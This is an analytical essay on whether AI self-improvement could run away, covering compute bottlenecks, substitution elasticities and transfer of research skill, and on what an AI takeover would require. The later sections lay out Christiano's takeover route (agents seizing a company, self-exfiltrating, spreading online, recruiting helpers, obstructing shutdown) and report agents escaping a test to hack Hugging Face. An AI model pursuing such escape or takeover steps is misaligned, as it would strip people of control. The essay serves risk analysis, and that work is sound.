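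Even if Garicano and Imas are right, harder ideas don't imply that $r$ is below 1. Chip density doubled about 22 times over the roughly 45 years in Bloom's example, while the number of researchers doubled a little over four times. That puts $r$ for chips at about 5, meaning that each doubling of research effort still produced about five doublings of density, even though ideas got much harder to find. This didn't lead to runaway growth in the chip industry because people, rather than chips, did the research.

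Even steady progress on the usual scales requires more compute for each additional point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each point therefore takes about 17% more compute than the one before, and a ten-point gain takes nearly five times as much. Someone has to supply these exponentially growing inputs, and it is an open question whether AI could do so by itself.

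### A million researchers and the same chips

All these estimates treat research effort as one quantity, and Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power used for experiments. Sceptics of a software explosion argue that this hides the main obstacle, which is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. In their view, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the chips that a thousand human researchers use now.

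Economists describe how far one input can stand in for another with a constant-elasticity production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort $F$ as

$$F=\left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+(1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $K$ is experiment compute, $L$ is research labour and $\gamma$ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, so enough labour can make up for scarce chips. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input sets a ceiling. At exactly 1 the function becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

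Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input, gives them equal weight ($\gamma=0.5$) and never gets more chips. The table shows its research effort relative to the start as labour grows.

| Growth in research labour | $\sigma=0.5$ | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

Going from a thousand researchers to a million doubles research effort if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by 266 if $\sigma$ is 2. If $\sigma$ is above 1, progress runs away whenever $r$ is above 1, as in the simple model. If $\sigma$ is 1 and the weights are equal, a runaway requires $r$ above 2. Whitfill and Wu show that if $\sigma$ is below 1, a runaway is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. They think this is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused a runaway.

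But even with a ceiling on effort, progress over a single year could be dangerous. With equal weights, the ceiling is twice the present effort at $\sigma=0.5$ but 16 times at $\sigma=0.8$. Suppose that $r$ is 1, that efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year, and that AI labour becomes unlimited overnight. At the lower ceiling, the company makes about 1.1 ordinary years of software progress in the next twelve months, because doubling effort once barely makes up for the end of its yearly growth. At the higher ceiling, it makes about two years' progress in the first six months and then slows sharply. So a proof that chips and labour are complements would rule out a singularity, but bounding the near-term risk would require a good estimate of how strongly they complement each other.

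### Opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that a company that can easily replace people with chips will do so when chips get cheaper relative to wages. $\sigma$ is then the slope of log chips per person against the log ratio of wages to chip prices. Chips became much cheaper, and the companies used many more of them per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, well within the range where a software explosion is possible.

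They then changed one assumption. As frontier models grow, useful experiments may have to grow too, so the input that matters might be the number of experiments near frontier size rather than raw computing power. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies did not shift their spending towards people. With this change, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

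| Data used | $\sigma$, raw compute | $\sigma$, frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check. That is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 in the left-hand column is on the other side of 1. It is too close to 1 for the difference to mean much. The choice between the columns matters far more than any question the data can settle. Whitfill and Wu note that the first version has better data, but that adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer if that version were correct.

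The right-hand column also has a serious problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute and assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-size experiments, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, although the two sources may not define research in the same way. An error in the assumed ratio would change $\sigma$ only if the ratio was wrong by a different factor in different years.

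Neither column describes the conditions of an intelligence explosion. Chips per researcher kept rising during those ten years, whereas automation would cut that ratio a thousandfold. Even a perfect estimate would have to be extrapolated far outside the range of the past data.

### Ways around the bottleneck

People who doubt that a shortage of chips will hold AI researchers back point to several ways to get more out of each chip. The simplest is to run smaller experiments. If results from a training run a thousandth of frontier size carry over to the full model, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power of one frontier run. Human researchers already do this, so it eases the shortage only if AI keeps getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. Gundlach's results are discouraging here, because innovations that help mainly at large scale are hard to spot in small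 tests.

Companies expected to have ever more compute, so they had good reason to look for methods that suit large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the pattern. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might find plenty of other methods by looking for them.

Choosing better experiments would also help, which is why forecasters care so much about research taste. If one experiment in ten now produces something useful, a researcher who always chose well would get ten times as many useful results from the same chips. This gain is large but limited, and METR found that public models were weakest at judgement.

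Reducing the computing power needed to run AI frees chips for experiments, but this gain is also limited. A company that splits its research chips evenly between running AI researchers and testing their ideas could at most double its experiments, even if the researchers needed no chips. More efficient training doesn't necessarily allow more frontier-size tests, because it makes the experiments and the frontier run more effective in the same proportion. A company that keeps its largest run on the same number of chips can therefore do no more tests near that size than before.

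The strongest reply is that many gains need little compute. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, describes a study he ran with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, comparing public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic text. Patel argues that ordinary machine-learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so AIs doing research could too. The study used at most about $100,000 of computing, a trivial sum for a frontier company. It is less certain that its results hold at frontier scale, for the reason given in Gundlach's work.

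Easy gains may also run out quickly. If the software that runs on a chip already uses half of its capacity, perfect software could only double the output. If training consists of two necessary steps that use equal amounts of compute, reducing one step's compute to zero halves the total, and further work on that step saves nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts in which AI rapidly improves whatever it can easily test, and progress then stalls on the rest. Such a spurt could account for some of Anthropic's recent acceleration, since a METR employee attributed much of it to compute efficiency.

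### Naam's diminishing returns

In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argued that each gain in AI capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, that faster progress needs exponentially more compute and money, and that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating.

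METR's November findings made the last claim out of date. Anthropic's pace had about doubled, and OpenAI's pretraining loss was falling much faster than before. But the extra speed may depend on growing budgets and staff, so it doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, and Naam's number needs a separate check.

Cunningham and colleagues, writing the same month as Naam, offer one. In their model the loop sustains itself if

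$$r\times u\times 6.5>1$$

where $u$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 6.5 is the number of points that a company gains when software efficiency rises by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. With $r$ at 1, $u$ has to be at least 15%. To see how close the industry was, they took the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, and spreading that over 16 points gives about 9% a point. On this measure the loop needed to be about 1.7 times stronger.

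Much of the gap between 1.7 and Naam's 5 to 10 may come from the difference between a researcher's productivity and the company's total research effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that effort rises by less than productivity, because labour is only one input. Greenblatt's and Todd's figures imply that progress speeds up by the productivity gain raised to the power 0.39. Under that rule, a fourfold gain adds only about 3.4% a point, and the loop would need to be about 4.5 times stronger, close to the bottom of Naam's range.

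The conclusion is sensitive to $r$. Replacing 1 with Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 for language models lowers the threshold to about 8% a point. Cunningham's 9% would just exceed that, but the lower figure of 3.4% would still fall well short. The gains reported in staff polls have also risen. At $r=1$, reaching the threshold over 16 points would take nearly a twelvefold gain, and by October Anthropic's staff were reporting one that large. But they were using a stronger model, so their gain covers more than 16 points, and they probably overstated it.

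Naam is therefore probably right that the loop could not yet sustain itself in the summer of 2026, but his estimate of how far it fell short is much less certain. He acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each extra point has been rising, so an average over the past year and a half is of little use for predicting the next model.

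### METR's search for bottlenecks

METR, which saw Anthropic's internal data, could assess these limits better than any outside economist. It found no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months in algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data. It also found no strong diminishing returns, which it took as a sign of significant risk that the acceleration would continue.

METR is not confident in that finding, and because the analysis behind it is redacted, outsiders can't see how much compute the company has for experiments or how quickly returns are falling.

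The finding is also limited in two ways. Anthropic can expect to have more chips in a year, so progress could continue even if a software loop on a fixed stock of chips would stall. And a bottleneck may not be visible until there is much more AI labour than there is now. With equal weights on labour and chips, the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI implied by METR's estimates fits an elasticity of 0.5 if AI has multiplied research labour by 5.7, and an elasticity of 2 if AI has multiplied it by 2.6. Both multiples lie between Greenblatt's spring estimate of 1.6 and the staff's estimate of 12. If research labour then grew another tenfold on the same chips, research effort would rise to about 2 times its level without AI if the elasticity is 0.5, and about 9 times if it is 2.

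## Whether skill at AI research carries over to everything else

A runaway loop would produce systems that are extremely good at improving AI. Overpowering human institutions would take many other abilities, such as persuading officials, running long operations and controlling machines. The factor $P(C\mid R)$ depends on whether the loop would produce those abilities too.

An AI that does AI research doesn't need broad abilities itself. It only has to work out how to train a successor that has them, just as engineers who play chess badly have built programs that beat grandmasters. Patel relies on this distinction in answering critics of his forecasts. He accepts that current AI is worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't work as his video editor. But GPT-6 does nearly everything far better than GPT-3 did, and Patel expects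 automated research to fit the roughly six years of progress between those two models into one year. The resulting AI would be broadly capable even if the AI that did the research was a specialist.

### Why the loop might stall in the data centre

Patel has also made many of the arguments against skill at AI research carrying over to other work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that models have improved mainly because companies gave them more and better data, one skill at a time. Each skill takes hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules. Companies advertise for specialists to convert old documents into polished Word files. A person has heard and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

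If models become good only at what they practise, AI researchers in a data centre can improve only the skills that a model can practise there. Models can practise coding and mathematics in a data centre, but they can practise governing a country or fighting a war there only in simulation. Scores on a company's own tests could then climb steeply while the models' abilities outside the data centre barely changed, and the company might not notice the difference.

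In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used a similar argument against the idea of an imminent explosion. Some forecasters expected companies to build a superhuman AI researcher first and let a million copies of it discover how to learn efficiently from experience. Patel called this "super implausible", because people had worked on the problem for most of a century and the automated researchers would lack the basic learning abilities of children. He also took companies' spending on training AI to use Excel as a sign that they didn't expect it to learn on the job soon.

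Eleven months later Patel had changed his mind, and progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason.

### What happened in mathematics

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) predicts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 at the latest. Its evidence is how quickly AI went from weak to extraordinary at mathematics.

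| When | What AI did |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Solved hardly any problems from high-school competitions |
| 2025 | Won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| May 2026 | Disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs among a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart |
| July 2026 | Found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, on which polynomial maps can be reversed |
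| Autumn 2026 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours |
| November 2026 | Proved the Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers |

Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an internal OpenAI model produced the May result and Anthropic's Claude Fable the July one. The mathematician Noga Alon described the unit distance conjecture as arguably the best-known problem in its field. Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis with the mathematician Levent Alpoge. BetaKit (2026), a Canadian technology news site, reports a lecture in which Christiano argued that October's advances in mathematics surpassed those of the previous decade and asked what would happen if machine learning had such a month.

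Patel thinks it will, because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does best. Much of the progress in both comes from trying an enormous number of things and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. Its main mechanism, attention, was already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have combined the pieces two years earlier. If so, a system that has read the whole literature and never tires might find other combinations that people have missed.

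The example is suggestive, but it benefits from hindsight. The literature of 2015 also contained many combinations that would have failed, and a researcher at the time would have had to train models to find out which ones worked.

Ord objects that AI has automated proofs but has shown little sign that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research, because mathematicians prove conjectures largely to understand mathematics better, while AI companies mostly want models that work and would gladly use many small tricks that nobody understands.

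This reply is convincing for the many small improvements that make training cheaper. It is weaker if general ability depends on one missing idea, such as a way to learn from experience as efficiently as a person does. AI's results in mathematics show that it can solve very hard problems once someone has stated them precisely, but nobody has precisely stated the problem of learning that efficiently.

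AI's progress in mathematics is also evidence that skill in one field doesn't simply carry over to others. In *Grant Sanderson*, Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI able to win Olympiad gold could do anything a person can. Sanderson predicted that gold would be one more benchmark, and he was right. Models later solved problems that no mathematician had been able to solve, but still could not edit Patel's videos. The analogy between mathematics and AI research therefore supports a forecast that AI will become superb at AI research. The claim that everything else will follow rests on the separate fact that AI research, unlike mathematics, produces better AI.

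### Checking a proof and checking a training run

A program can check a proof with near certainty, even one too long for any person to read. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *AI #196*, the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17.4 million lines long before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

Automatic checking also makes training cheap. Toner explains in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* that a model can practise for as long as the company has computing power if a program can grade its answers. If people have to grade them, the model gets only as many attempts as the company can pay for, and grading takes longer.

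Machine-learning research falls between these cases. A program can score a newly trained model, but two runs of the same recipe get slightly different scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1%, and a researcher wants to catch a true 1% improvement four times out of five while accepting only one useless change in 20. The researcher needs about 13 runs with the change and 13 without it. For an improvement a quarter as large, the researcher needs about 200 of each.

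Testing many ideas produces more false positives. If ten ideas out of 1,000 work, this test passes about eight of them, along with about 50 that don't. Repeating the test on those 58 leaves about six good ideas and two or three bad ones. The search can therefore still succeed despite the noise, but it needs more resources, mostly computing power, whose limits the previous section covered. Christiano accepts that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by compute, but he points out that it also attracts far more attention and investment, because automating AI research is a major goal of the companies involved.

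More money would not help much with ideas that look bad at first. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel notes that Copernicus's model, in which planets circled the Sun, predicted their positions less accurately than the older Earth-centred model. Astronomers took a very long time to confirm the better theory. An automated search that kept only the best-scoring method each week would have discarded Copernicus's model. If the route to general learning starts with a method that scores worse than today's mature ones, such a search could keep improving the wrong methods.

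### Whether anyone can define the target

Cindy Wu, who responded to Patel's essay on X, says that he skips the hardest part, which is defining a metric that a model can't raise by cheating. Someone has to do this before AI can improve on the metric. In Wu's view, turning vague ideas of competence into such metrics is most of the work of building general AI, and Patel takes that work for granted when he says that AI will automate the production of data.

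Patel answers that good metrics already exist. One is the pretraining loss on text that the model has not seen. He also suggests tests that don't depend on any particular way of building AI:

- how quickly a system masters a video game it has never seen;
- how many open mathematical problems it can solve;
- whether a system that has read only texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

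OpenAI's record of pretraining loss supports Wu more than Patel, because a company that watched only this number would have missed most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Failure on the relativity test would reveal almost nothing, because physicists reached the theory with two more centuries of experiments and mathematics. METR's November tests also support Wu, because public models failed to design useful evaluations, which is the skill Wu has in mind.

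Patel relies on his study of public training sets, which suggests that ordinary machine-learning researchers can do the data work. But that study covers pretraining, and the hundreds of experts per skill that his earlier essay describes mostly contribute to the later stages of training, where today's models learn to do jobs.

His more persuasive reply is that learning methods have tended to spread well beyond the problems they were designed for. Researchers built the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting text of all kinds and at generating images. Reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple coding, and now help in many fields. The spread has been uneven, with the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, but it has happened repeatedly. An AI research workforce could therefore optimise on problems with clear answers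 and still produce methods that work elsewhere.

### Learning to act in the world from inside a data centre

Even good learning methods need something to learn from. Engineers who train robots in simulation often find that the skills fail on real machines, a problem they call the sim-to-real gap. For example, a robot that walks perfectly on a simulated floor with the same friction everywhere may slip on a wet tile. Similarly, a model that practises negotiating against another model may learn to exploit habits that no human negotiator has.

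In his interview with Patel, Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He also expects superintelligence to be good at learning from real-world experience. If he is right, the system wouldn't need fully developed skills when it left the data centre, because it could acquire them quickly afterwards.

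The obvious way to produce such a learner is varied practice. Suppose a company trains a model on a million environments with different rules, and gives it a limited number of tries in each. Memorising any one environment won't help, so training rewards the model for working out unfamiliar rules quickly. The real world is then one more unfamiliar environment. Robotics engineers already use a simple version of this method when they randomly vary the friction, weight and lighting in a simulator, so that reality falls within the range the robot has practised on.

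Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more such training environments than companies have now. In a passage of his essay that Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes, he estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, since it would work ten times faster and never stop. Quantity alone would not close the gap, because if the environments all shared a mistake about the world, models trained in them would learn it. The automated engineers would have no experience outside the data centre either, so they would have to learn about such mistakes from records of what people have seen and done.

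How long the remaining gap takes to close depends on how much real practice the system needs. If a skill takes $N$ real-world trials with today's methods, the system can run $m$ trials a day, and better learning cuts the number needed by a factor of $k$, the time required is

$$T=\frac{N}{m\,k}$$

If a skill takes a million trials to learn and only a thousand can be run each day, a system that learns no more efficiently than today's needs 1,000 days, far too long for an intelligence explosion that lasts months. If self-improvement makes learning 1,000 times more efficient, the system can learn the same skill in one day.

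The loop could run for ten doublings, letting each chip run a thousand times as many AI researchers, while $N$ stayed the same. Patel wrote in his essay on data that models had perhaps made little recent progress at learning from fewer examples. That is a serious reason to doubt that faster ordinary progress would automatically produce Christiano's fast learner.

The number of daily trials, $m$, varies even more between fields. Millions of copies of a model can send messages, probe software or trade at the same time and share what they learn, while a company with 100 robots can practice with only 100 at a time. Skill would therefore probably transfer first to work that people do through computers. Slower transfer to other fields offers little reassurance, because takeover may not require ability in all of them.

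### Robots as a test case

Robotics is a useful place to look for general learning because existing hardware is already good enough for a lot of work. With very little training, people can operate today's robots remotely and do useful tasks with them. Patel therefore argued in December 2025 that robotics is mostly a learning problem, which a system able to learn like a person would largely solve. At the time, companies were instead collecting data from a thousand different homes to teach robots to pick up dishes and fold laundry.

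Expectations have since risen, even among people who doubt that an explosion is close. Noahpinion thinks the current type of AI looks able to master robotics and other physical tasks. In the November debate that Patel hosted, the researcher Ege Erdil predicted that by 2027 AI would control robots that do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He also expected it to beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for computer games. Yet his median date for full automation of human work is 2040.

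Erdil's forecasts are consistent with each other if AI can reach both milestones through heavy practice on each kind of task. A robot that learns to fold laundry by practising in thousands of homes may be no better at repairing a pump. Folding laundry at human speed would be useful evidence that the sim-to-real gap is shrinking, but weak evidence of general learning unless the robot had needed little practice.

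### What the economy shows so far

Revenue from AI so far is a reason to doubt that AI is becoming generally capable. If it were, companies should be able to give it more and more kinds of work, and revenue should grow as they do. In their November interview, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing when METR had found that AI progress had doubled. Patel has argued for a year and a half that the models' inability to learn on the job limits how productive they are. He also notes that IT makes up only about 1% of the economy and that well-specified coding, where AI does best, is a small part of IT.

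Growth can slow while progress speeds up, since the same yearly gain in dollars is a smaller percentage of a larger total. Slowing growth would be harder to explain if models were quickly becoming able to do most office work. METR's May survey found a similar gap between how much faster people worked and how much more their work was worth.

Noahpinion gives a reason not to read too much into this. Studies of electrification and of computer-controlled machines suggest that a technology adds little to productivity in a given use until it is good enough to be worth adopting. Productivity in that use then rises quickly before levelling off. Suppose a job costs $100 when a person does it, an AI attempt plus a human check costs $60, and the person has to redo every failure. Using AI then saves money only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time. An improvement from 20% to 55% saves the company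 nothing, but a further improvement to 90% saves it $30 a job.

Profits and productivity could stay flat while general ability rises a long way, then jump in many industries within a short time. They also lag because firms need time to reorganise work, sign contracts and retrain staff. An AI company that uses a new model for its own research skips most of those delays, as would a hostile system acting for itself. Weak economic results lower the best estimate of how general today's models are, but they can't set an upper bound on what a system could do after a year of much faster progress.

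### Results that would show transfer early

The most informative results would come from tasks that nobody trained the model to do. A developer could divide its tests into fields for which it has built training environments and fields for which it hasn't, and compare the gains from one model to the next on a common scale:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{gain in untrained fields}}{\text{gain in trained fields}}$$

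If a new model gains 10 points in trained fields and 2 in the others, $\tau$ is 0.2. At that rate, an intelligence explosion that added 50 points in coding and mathematics would add only 10 elsewhere. If $\tau$ rose towards 1 over several releases, that would suggest the methods were becoming general. Outsiders could not calculate $\tau$, because only the developer knows what it trained on, and material from a supposedly untrained field can enter the training data through ordinary text.

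Patel's test with an unseen video game is easier for outsiders to run. Testers could commission new games, keep them secret and count how many hours a model must play to match a person who has played for one hour. A fall from thousands of hours to a few would be much stronger evidence of general learning ability than winning every game on Steam, because a developer could have trained the model on those games. Testers could also count how many real-world attempts a robot needs to learn a household task that wasn't in its training data.

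In these tests, a sharp fall in the amount of practice models need would be strong evidence that skill was carrying over, and it could appear before AI had taken over the last parts of AI research. But a run of poor results wouldn't rule out transfer later. If efficient learning depends on a single discovery, the ratio could stay near 0.2 for many releases and then rise abruptly once an AI researcher makes that discovery.

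## What overpowering human institutions would take

Skill at AI research might carry over to other fields, and a runaway loop might produce systems better than the best people at nearly everything. Even then, whether those systems could overpower governments would depend partly on the resistance they met. Armies, police forces, courts, power companies and billions of people would react once they noticed what was happening.

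Benchmarks measure what an AI can do, not how institutions would respond to it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the research nonprofit MIRI, points out that within a year AI went from never beating even the weakest Go professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has fixed rules, whereas a government could cut off an AI's electricity, change the law, call up reserves or ask its allies for help, and it would probably do more of these things as the threat became clearer.

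Economists who study conflict often use a formula that Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980 for contests over political favours:

$$P(\text{attackers win})=\frac{A^m}{A^m+D^m}$$

Here $A$ is the attackers' strength, $D$ is the defenders' strength, and $m$ sets how decisive an advantage in strength is. With $m$ at 1, attackers twice as strong as the defenders win 67% of the time, and attackers half as strong win 33%. With $m$ at 4, the chances are 94% and 6%. In that case, someone who estimated that the two sides were equally strong, but could be off by a factor of two either way, could only place the attackers' chance of winning between 6% and 94%. For a conflict between AI systems and a country, nobody has even a unit for measuring $A$ and $D$.

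### What faster software could supply

A few months of very fast software progress would greatly increase some of the resources a takeover might draw on and barely increase others.

| Resource | What software progress could add | What it also depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | Twice as many on the same chips for each doubling of efficiency | Chips, electricity and access to data centres |
| Speed | Faster thinking and planning | The pace of everything outside the computer |
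| Cyber capability | Better and cheaper ways to find weaknesses | How quickly defenders repair their systems |
| Persuasion | Better arguments, suited to each listener | Access to people, and their trust |
| Money | Income from work done online | Banks and companies that can freeze it |
| Human helpers | Ways to find, pay or deceive them | Their loyalty and silence |
| Physical machines | Better control of machines that already exist | Factories, materials, power and repairs |

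Software improvements help most by increasing the number of copies that can run. If Patel is right that one automated researcher would do the work of about 50 people, a million copies would match a workforce of 50 million. Ten more doublings of software efficiency would allow about a billion copies on the same chips.

The copies could also think very quickly. According to *The Problem*, transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. Much of that speed would be wasted when dealing with the outside world, because a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for a delivery or an official's reply.

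Better software helps least with obtaining physical machines. If the world's stock of capable robots doubled every six months, which would be extraordinarily fast for manufacturing, a thousandfold increase, or ten doublings, would take five years. In the earlier example with $r$ at 1.2, a software loop makes ten doublings in 19 months. The slower pace of manufacturing is a strong argument against a takeover by newly built robot armies within a year. It is a weaker argument against a takeover by systems that seize existing machines or get people to do the physical work.

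### Christiano's account of a takeover

In his Hinton Lectures, delivered over three nights in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano gave the fullest recent account of how such systems might win. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth. A president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one ordinary person trying to stop the US military.

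Christiano said in a lecture that if progress continues as it has since 2018, the world could have billions of AI systems in four years (BetaKit, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, 2026). He said they would outperform the best people at everything, think far faster and pursue their goals relentlessly. He sees advantages for them in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons.

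In Christiano's account, as reported in El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026), a system could first gain control of one company, then spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies, growing stronger as it went. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) summarises the version Christiano gave on Patel's podcast. In that version, a company's own AI agents take control of it from the inside and copy themselves out. Billions of copies then take over internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

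The order matters because each step provides what the next one needs. A company has chips, the chips run copies, and the copies can earn money and find helpers. The account works only if the systems gain resources faster than defenders take them back. If the systems add 50% to their resources each week and defenders then remove 30% of the total, the systems still grow by 5% a week and are about 13 times as strong after a year. If defenders remove 40% instead, the systems shrink by 10% a week and have almost nothing left after a year. A modest difference in how well people respond could decide the outcome, and nobody has measured either percentage.

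Most of the argument predates the events of 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, writes that it is remarkably close to what Christiano might have said in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano also gave a talk in February 2023, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, which he introduced as "a little bit on the crazier end". This summer, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which makes the first steps of Christiano's route to takeover more believable. The hack is only weak evidence for the last steps, because those agents never had to hold anything against a government trying to take it back.

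### Why switching them off is harder than it sounds

AI systems need electricity, and people can cut it. Christiano doubts that this would be enough, largely for political reasons. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes him as saying that a hostile system could recruit allies, play people with conflicting goals against each other, and hide who was responsible. If a government took drastic action, he said, a person on the street might not know whether AI had caused the problem or whether the government or a technology company was abusing AI.

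A shutdown would also be very expensive. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British hardware lab that builds tools to verify how AI chips are used. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks that if the United States and China agreed to pause AI training next month, they would have to shut data centres down entirely. That would end the ordinary uses of those chips, which is a strong reason to wait for more proof of danger. Milton estimates that only about 50 engineers worldwide are working on verification methods that would let the ordinary uses continue.

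A government that acted alone would also have to worry about its rivals. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading companies is so weak that a powerful model held back for safety reasons, or the methods for building it, would have a good chance of leaking or being stolen. He considers it especially dangerous if the United States decides that further development is unsafe when an adversary already has the technology. The United States would then have to either continue work it considers dangerous or stop while the other country goes on.

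These are good reasons to doubt that governments could stop AI everywhere at short notice. Stopping the systems at a single company is much easier, and the company might do it in an hour if it noticed in time. Frontier models also need a lot of specialised hardware, so escaped copies would have few places to run in large numbers. Christiano's case therefore depends heavily on the systems spreading before anyone acts. He expects them to try, since they would prefer to face people who were distracted and whose tools they had already hacked.

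### Human helpers, rival systems and defenders

Governments depend on the cooperation of very large numbers of people, any of whom can refuse an order. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, which is about people using AI to seize power, warns that leaders could avoid the need for human supporters by replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them. Hostile AI systems would also need human cooperation while people still fly the aircraft and run the power stations. They would have to win over, deceive or threaten many of these people, any one of whom could raise the alarm.

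Automation weakens this protection, but slowly, because armies and ministries usually take years to buy and test new equipment. The protection is therefore one of the better reasons to expect a takeover to be slower than the software progress behind it.

Rival AI systems are a less reliable protection. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's best models are about six months behind America's. At an ordinary pace, with software efficiency tripling every year, a developer six months ahead can run about 1.7 times as many copies on the same number of chips. If efficiency doubled every month, the same developer could run 64 times as many. Competitors could therefore restrain each other's systems while progress is steady, but $P(C\mid R)$ is conditional on progress having run away.

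Systems from different companies might also cooperate against people, especially if similar training had given them similar faults. Sceptics reply that systems with different goals would have as much reason to fight or expose each other as to cooperate. The coalition is a weak point in many takeover stories. Christiano's version relies on it less, because a single company's agents multiply fast enough to outgrow everyone else's.

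*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says that by March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had hacking ability comparable to a nation state's. Defenders can use AI too. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an effort to head off the resulting security crisis by finding flaws before attackers do.

Finding a software flaw takes only programs and chips, but repairing it usually takes a person who understands the code, tests the change and persuades others to install it. In an intelligence explosion, attackers could therefore improve faster than defenders, at least until defenders trusted AI to make the repairs too. Defenders would then have to be sure that the AI making them was not hostile.

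### Extinction, loss of control and disruption

People who argue about whether AI could defeat humanity often mean different things by defeat: a temporary disruption, a loss of control, or extinction. In a temporary disruption, attacks might stop payments or hospital services for weeks, but people repair the damage and governments stay in charge. After a loss of control, most people might still be alive but unable to change who or what makes the decisions.

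RAND, an American research organisation, examined only extinction in its 2025 analysis. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, it found that AI could conceivably cause human extinction but that doing so would be extremely difficult. It also found that pandemics were a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI would need to aim for extinction, control the physical systems that could cause it, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and survive without anyone to maintain it.

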